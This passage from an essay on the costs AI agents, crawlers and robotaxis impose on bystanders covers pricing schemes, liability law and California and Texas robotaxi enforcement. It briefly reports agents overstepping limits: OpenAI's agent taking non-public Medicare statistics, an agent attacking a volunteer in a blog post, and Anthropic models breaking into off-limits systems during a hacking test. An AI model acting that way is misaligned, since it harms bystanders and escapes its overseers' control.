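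Most of the known money comes from individual contracts. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 deals between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Rijo cites one between OpenAI and News Corp worth more than $250 million over five years, and notes that such deals go mostly to the largest publishers. Other sites can use Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in September 2025, to publish their terms and prices in a form crawlers can read. This saves negotiation, but like robots.txt, the standard can't make crawler operators pay.

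### Paying for pages or for answers

Cloudflare is moving toward paying publishers when an AI service uses their work. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, calls crawling "a crude measure of value", since a company may crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers. But crawling is a much better measure of server load, and under pay per use, the operator of a crawler that downloads a page a thousand times owes nothing if the page is never cited.

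Conroy also reports that more than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed. Charging per download discourages this. Cloudflare's launch post describes billing only for successful responses (codes in the 200s), so the short "not modified" reply (code 304) should be free. At the minimum price, a crawler that downloads a page daily would pay 36.5 cents a year. If the page changes once a year and the crawler checks for changes before downloading, it would pay about a tenth of a cent.

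Charges per download are also easier to check, because each one matches a request in the site's own logs. Pay per use relies on buyers to report their uses (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*).

A newer Cloudflare product, the Monetization Gateway, comes closer to charging for load. Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, say prices can depend on the number of calls, the megabytes sent or the computing power used. Agents pay through x402, an open protocol for payments in web requests, at first with stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. Mohanadasan (2026), in *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page*, showed Claude making such a payment. The gateway was in closed beta by October 2026. Amazon Web Services had added a similar option in June, according to The Defiant.

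### Fees on trades, puzzles and road space

Some blockchains already charge more when they are busier. On Ethereum, the base fee rises by 12.5% after a full block and falls by 12.5% after an empty one. It more than triples after ten full blocks in a row, which take about two minutes. The network destroys this fee, so whoever assembles a block can't profit by filling it with their own transactions.

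Arbitrage bots' share of computation on Base was much lower after Base introduced a minimum fee, which is some of the best evidence that fees reduce wasted attempts. But Base also changed how it ordered transactions, and the estimates from before and after used different methods to identify bots, so the fee may not explain the whole drop.

Fees can also discourage useful activity. Some stock exchanges charge traders who send far more orders than they complete. In April 2012, Canada's market regulator began billing brokers for surveillance based partly on how many messages they sent. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that trades, quotes and cancellations then fell by about 30%, while the gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 9%. Investors who had sent hardly any messages therefore paid more to trade.

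Proof-of-work also imposes a price, but it costs readers far more than scrapers, and the site receives none of it. At four cents per hour of processor time, the 65,536-attempt puzzle costs a scraper less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. A reader who waits two seconds and values the time at $20 an hour loses about 1.1 cents, roughly 15,000 times as much. Making the puzzle hard enough to cost the scraper a tenth of a cent would lengthen the reader's wait to about 46 minutes.

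A charge for blocking a road could be based on the delay formula. At $20 per vehicle-hour, a robotaxi that blocks the lane with 600 vehicles an hour would owe $250 for 10 minutes and $1,000 for 20. Its operator could then compare this charge with the cost of hiring more remote staff.

Cities could charge for empty miles as well. New York's congestion charge began in January 2025 with a fixed amount per taxi or app ride, regardless of how far the car drives empty. At Waymo's ratio of 85 empty miles to 100 with a passenger, a fee of ten cents per empty mile would add $8.50 to the cost of those 100 miles and encourage Waymo to have its cars wait nearby. But a true Pigouvian charge would also apply to cars with passengers and vary by street and time of day.

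### Who avoids the price, and who can't afford it

A charge has to reach the right party. With x402, a site can charge callers without identifying them, because the payment itself grants access. That helps with callers who are willing to pay, but the site still has to recognize scrapers that pose as readers. Stack Overflow says that some bots now use full browsers and load the site's ads, so advertisers pay to show ads to software. If prices lead more crawlers to pose as readers, advertisers will bear more of the cost.

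False identities also defeat the Clarke payment. Suppose a site's owner would lose 10 from a crawl that A values at 100. If the owner registers as two sites and claims a loss of 200 for each, the crawl doesn't happen. Neither site pays anything, because the claim for the other would have been enough to block the crawl.

Prices also favor agents with rich principals. In the crawl auction, A's 100 might be a small convenience for a hedge fund, while B's 80 might be all a patient can spend on finding a clinical trial. Giving everyone a free allowance and charging only above it would help. But a scraper with 100,000 home connections could collect 100,000 allowances, which brings back the identity problem.

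Even a charge that measures E perfectly can deter too much exploration if it ignores S, the benefit to other people. A principal who pays E will skip every trial with V between c + E − S and c + E, although society would gain from it. The correct charge is E − S, which is a subsidy when S is larger than E. An agent that helps build a public archive might merit a subsidy, while the kettle agent's principal should pay the full E because that agent discards what it finds. A site's owner can't tell from a request which kind of agent sent it.

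The owner also has no particular reason to charge E. A site with unique content can charge as much as buyers will pay. If a page costs 0.06 cents to serve and the price is one cent, an agent that values the page at half a cent will leave, although a lower price could have benefited both sides. The Internet Governance Project's *Cloudflare Declares Content Independence* (2025) treats default blocking combined with a marketplace as a form of "data enclosure". Agents that leave may go to a free site instead, so one site's price can increase another's load.

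Prices work best for small, frequent acts that the owner would permit for a fee. Australia's health agency had not offered access to its non-public Medicare statistics at any price, but OpenAI's agent took them.

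## Who is liable, and what penalties exist?

When an agent takes something from a bystander without consent, the law may make someone pay for it afterwards. *Liability* is a duty to compensate whoever was harmed, while a *penalty* is a fine or the loss of a permit. Both can also make operators more careful if they expect to get caught.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under *negligence*, people who cause harm pay only if they took too little care, while under *strict liability* they pay however careful they were. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Careful drivers sometimes hurt people but owe nothing under negligence, so that rule gives them no reason to drive less. Strict liability gives them a reason both to drive carefully and to skip trips that aren't worth the risk.

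The same holds for the agent that looks for a cheap kettle. Each check costs its principal a tenth of a cent and the site two cents. Suppose requesting only the price instead of the whole page would cost the principal another tenth of a cent and cut the site's cost to half a cent. A court that applied negligence would expect the agent to take that precaution.

| Rule | Precaution | Sites checked | Cost to the sites | Net gain to everyone |
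|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | 63 | $1.26 | $0.63 |
| Negligence | Yes | 44 | $0.22 | $1.62 |
| Strict liability | Yes | 23 | $0.12 | $1.69 |

Here a negligence rule achieves nearly as much as strict liability because the precaution removes most of the harm. If no precaution existed, the agent would still check 63 sites under a negligence rule, while strict liability would cut the search to 13 and raise the net gain from $0.63 to $1.46.

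Shavell assumes that courts judge how carefully someone acted but not how often. To judge whether someone acted too often, a court would need to know what each act was worth. Courts have no practical way to learn this for car trips, but it is somewhat easier for agents, whose deployers can log every request. A court could ask why an agent searched 63 sites for one kettle, though it would still have to guess what searching the fortieth site was worth to the buyer.

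Strict liability, like a fee paid to the site, can leave the site with little reason to fix its own mistakes. Courts can reduce the payment when the site was careless. But Shavell showed that no liability rule leads both sides to choose the right amount of activity.

### Why most bystanders never sue

Both rules work only if bystanders sue or the operator expects them to, and nobody sues over two cents. If only one harm in 100 leads to a payment, an operator who is strictly liable for two cents per check will treat each check as costing 0.02 cents. A court could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by 100, but courts rarely multiply damages for ordinary carelessness.

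Some larger losses don't qualify for compensation. US courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, where the defendant neither injured the claimant nor damaged their property. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents away. A driver who loses an hour's pay behind a stopped robotaxi would probably be denied compensation for the same reason.

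An operator may also be unable to pay for the harm. If someone with $10,000 in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm, the expected harm is $10,000, but the operator expects to lose only $100 because they can't lose more than they have. Compulsory insurance helps because insurers have a reason to charge careless operators more. Robotaxi companies in Texas must certify that they have motor insurance, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV, 2026), but nobody is required to insure a crawler.

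A harmed bystander must also work out whom to sue. A developer trains the model, a deployer builds the product and decides how often it retries, and a user gives it a task. Under negligence, each can blame the carelessness of the other two. The right defendant also depends on the harm. The deployer can most easily prevent excessive retries, but only a developer can train away the recklessness that Anthropic found in its own models. If someone tells an agent to email 300 strangers, the fault is mostly the user's.

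One solution would be to make the deployer liable to the bystander first and let the deployer recover the money from the developer or user by contract. The bystander would then have to find only one company. That is easy with a robotaxi because it carries a license plate, but it is often impossible with a scraper that routes its traffic through home internet connections.

Alan Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose identifiers for agents and ways to tie an agent's actions to a legal identity. The user's name need not be public. A trusted company could hold it and release it only to a court, for example. With such a system, Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib volunteer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, would have had somebody to complain to on the first day. But as with signed requests, the operators a bystander most wants to sue may be the ones who refuse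 to take part.

### When does a crawler trespass?

Website owners in the United States can sue for *trespass to chattels*, an old legal claim for interference with someone else's movable property. A federal court in California applied it to a web crawler in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000). Bidder's Edge ran an auction-comparison site, and its crawler requested eBay's pages up to about 100,000 times a day, roughly 1.5% of all requests to eBay. The company continued after eBay objected and tried to block the crawler.

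The judge ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, even though a load of 1.5% hardly slows a server down, reasoning that other companies would otherwise do the same until eBay's customers could no longer get through. This reasoning also answers any one of many small clients that argues the server would have been fine with its requests alone.

The California Supreme Court limited liability in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee had sent six critical emails over nearly two years to up to 35,000 of the company's staff, and Intel argued that the staff had lost working time reading them. The court ruled, four to three, that lost time wasn't enough for liability. The emails had to damage the computers or impair their operation, or threaten to, and they had not.

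The server in the GLAM-E survey that bots pushed to 100% of capacity would easily meet that test. git.kernel.org, where scrapers keep about a sixth of the processor cores busy, probably would too. The operators of both servers would still have to find out whom to sue. The volunteers who read false bug reports for curl can often tell who sent them, but the hours they spend reading don't count under *Hamidi*.

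A second possible claim comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It covers intentional access to a computer without authorization, and a private claimant usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Those losses can include the cost of responding to the intrusion, which doesn't count under the *Hamidi* test. But in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that scraping pages open to everyone probably doesn't count as access without authorization. The court added that a website might still sue for trespass to chattels.

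The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI broke the US copyright rule against bypassing technical locks when it ignored robots.txt. A federal judge in New York rejected that claim in December 2025, comparing the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which does not control access to a lawn. The ruling decides only whether robots.txt is a lock. A site might still use the file as evidence that a crawler's operator knew the crawler was unwelcome.

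A site has a much stronger claim when an agent enters password-protected accounts. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop inside a customer's Amazon account. Perplexity argued that the customers had given permission. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found that Amazon was likely to win because Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well, and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of the accounts. The order was preliminary and did not decide the lawsuit, and an appeals court suspended it later that month.

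If that reasoning holds, the law best protects large companies that can put their services behind a login. A free archive that wants to stay open has to show that a crawler impaired its servers. Amazon's case had little to do with server load, since a shopping agent might request no more pages than the customer would have.

The hacking law doesn't fit the break-ins of 2026 well because it requires intent. The systems were plainly off limits, but Anthropic meant its models to attack a practice machine. A negligence claim seems to fit better, because Anthropic left an internet connection open during a hacking test and didn't notice for months what the models were doing with it. Under strict liability, the victims wouldn't have to prove negligence.

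### California's robotaxi rules

On the roads, public agencies can act without waiting for a bystander to sue, but for years they had few ways to do so. According to The Washington Times (2025), state law made robotaxis immune from moving violations, and parking tickets were possibly one of the only ways to fine them. California's DMV could suspend or revoke a company's permit, but it had no milder sanction.

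New rules followed on April 28, 2026. Since July 1, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a *notice of noncompliance* to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the incident as dangerous. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that a manufacturer may lose its permit if it fails to do so.

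California State Assembly staff pointed out before a June hearing that the violation itself carries no set penalty. They also noted that police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the department relies on the company to report itself. The notices may still matter as evidence if the DMV later considers restricting a permit.

Companies must also answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. During the December 2025 blackout, San Francisco's longest wait was 53 minutes. Emergency officials can now order robotaxis to leave or avoid an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The two-minute limit covers only passing on the order, so a car waiting for advice from an overloaded remote assistant could receive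 it and stay where it is.

The DMV's new intermediate sanctions are probably the most useful part of the package. The DMV can reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, ban it from certain roads or weather, or require a person in the car. To get a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing that it has dealt with the problem. These restrictions suit harm from trial and error because they can stop the trials that go badly and let the others continue.

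### Fines for blocking emergency crews

California's cities wanted stricter rules for robotaxi companies. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, pointed out that companies had no duty to send anyone when their cars broke down or blocked a street, which could leave the job to local emergency staff. On September 30, 2026, the governor signed Senate Bill 1246 to change this. The law takes effect on July 1, 2028.

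Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a manufacturer must immediately send a technician when one of its cars gets stuck and obstructs traffic, or when an emergency official asks for one. If a shared fault is likely to immobilize much of a fleet, the company must also tell the affected cities where its cars are. A city or county can sue for and keep up to $5,000 for each breach of these duties. It can also claim and keep up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

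People retrieved at most 63 cars during the blackout. If each retrieval had involved one breach, the $5,000 fines would have come to at most $315,000. That is about six times $53,000, a generous estimate of the value of all the time lost in traffic that night.

The $10,000 fine is harder to trigger. Its time limit starts when an official requests a technician, and an official who is on hold will have difficulty making that request. For the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late, San Francisco's records cover only 27 minutes, from the first call to Waymo to a point when staff were still asking when somebody would come. A court couldn't impose the larger fine on that evidence alone.

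The maximum also doesn't rise after 30 minutes. A robotaxi that blocks a lane carrying 600 vehicles an hour for half an hour causes about $2,250 in delay, at $20 per vehicle-hour. If it stays for two hours, the delay costs $36,000, but the maximum for that car is still $10,000. Delaying an ambulance on its way to a cardiac arrest could cost a hundred times that maximum.

The same law requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of cars expected to need remote help at once, and enough staff to respond immediately. This requirement addresses what went wrong in the blackout more directly than any other part of the law. But the new fines don't apply to it or to the 30-second rule for phone calls, so the DMV has to enforce both through permits.

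In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a federal bill to set nationwide standards for keeping robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

### The freeway order and the Texas rules

The DMV used its new powers against Waymo on November 11, 2026, when it banned the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On November 5, three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

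Before Waymo can carry passengers on California freeways again, it has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has set no timeline. Meanwhile, Waymo can carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a specialist in the car. Under the old rules, the department could only have suspended the whole service or asked Waymo to stop voluntarily.

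Texas has a similar power but plans to use it less. Its DMV authorizes driverless operators and can restrict, suspend or revoke their authorizations, while police enforce traffic laws. Companies must certify, among other things, that their cars can reach a safe state after a system failure and that they have given the state police an emergency plan. The state began enforcing the requirements in mid-2026 and opened a public complaint process, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

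The Dallas Express reports that the department will review complaints about driving that could cause death or serious injury and is unlikely to act on anything less. A robotaxi that makes 40 people on a bus late for work would fall below that threshold. The Waymo that blocked an ambulance during the Austin shooting might have met it, depending on how badly hurt the people waiting for the ambulance were. The department may also suspend or revoke a company's authorization immediately if the company doesn't report a material change in its information within 30 days, according to the Office of the Texas Governor.

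### Do penalties change behavior?

San Francisco's parking tickets are the longest-running test of such penalties. Waymo received 589 tickets in 2024. It received 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026, according to city data that Gazetteer SF (2026) obtained. The 8,309 tickets from 2025 and 2026 cost $957,008, or about $115 each.

That increase doesn't show that the tickets failed, because Waymo's service grew quickly over the same period and nobody has published the number of tickets per trip. The locations of the tickets are more informative. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that 577 came from one address near Fisherman's Wharf and 369 from an address two blocks away. A company that wanted to avoid those tickets could have programmed its cars to use a different street. It seems that either stopping there was worth more to Waymo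 than the fines, or nobody checked where the tickets were coming from.

The fines are certainly small for the company. With about 1,200 cars in the Bay Area, they came to roughly $2 per car per day in 2026. The chance of getting a ticket matters as well as its price. To make an operator count the full harm H of an illegal stop, the fine F has to satisfy

F = H / q,

where q is the share of such stops that lead to a ticket. Suppose a robotaxi in a bus stop delays 40 passengers by two minutes, which costs them about $27 at $20 an hour. A $115 fine is then enough if the city tickets at least one stop in four. If it catches one in 50, the fine should be about $1,330.

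Some of these stops may also be the least bad choice. Waymo told The Washington Times that its cars usually stop in restricted zones when the alternative is a busy road or a place far from the rider's destination. Herger blames the city for giving so much curb space to parked private cars. A higher fine would make some cars stop in traffic lanes instead, unless there were more legal places to stop.

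Fines can even increase the behavior they are meant to deter. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centers in Israel that began to fine parents who picked up their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. The usual explanation is that parents stopped feeling guilty and treated lateness as a service they were paying for. Managers of a robotaxi fleet may likewise come to see tickets as a fee for stopping where it is convenient.

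Losing permission to operate costs a company far more than parking tickets do. By September 2025, Waymo was providing over a million passenger trips a month in California. At an assumed $15 a trip, that is about $500,000 in revenue a day, so two days of a statewide suspension would cost Waymo as much in lost revenue as a year and a half of parking tickets. In 2023, Cruise lost its permit to carry passengers without a driver. It never got the permit back, and General Motors eventually stopped funding the service.

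Waymo's response to the freeway order suggests that companies take restrictions seriously. It also stopped freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority. But Waymo had already paused freeway trips in May without a DMV order, and in June it reported more than a dozen drives into closed freeway work zones to federal regulators. It resumed the trips later in the year, and the problem came back. Letting the company judge when its own fix was good enough didn't protect road workers. This time the DMV will decide when freeway trips can resume in California, but it is too early to tell whether that will work better.

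Bans can also put people at risk, because some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will now ride with human drivers, who may crash more often. That risk makes regulators reluctant to impose bans, and a penalty that companies don't expect has little effect, however large it is. As of June 2026, California's DMV had acted formally against only two robotaxi developers: Pony.ai, after a test car hit a road divider and a sign, and Cruise, after its car dragged a pedestrian and the company allegedly misled officials about it.

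Crawlers and other software agents don't need a public permit, so no agency can take one away. The nearest equivalent is removal from a private company's list of approved bots. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots in 2025 after accusing it of disguising its crawlers. Removal can shut a bot out of many websites at once, but Cloudflare sells access to those sites, and the accused company has no court to appeal to.

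No regulator in California or Texas seems to have restricted a robotaxi permit solely for delaying people. The closest case was in August 2023, when Cruise halved its fleet at the California DMV's request after its cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections. The reduction was formally voluntary.
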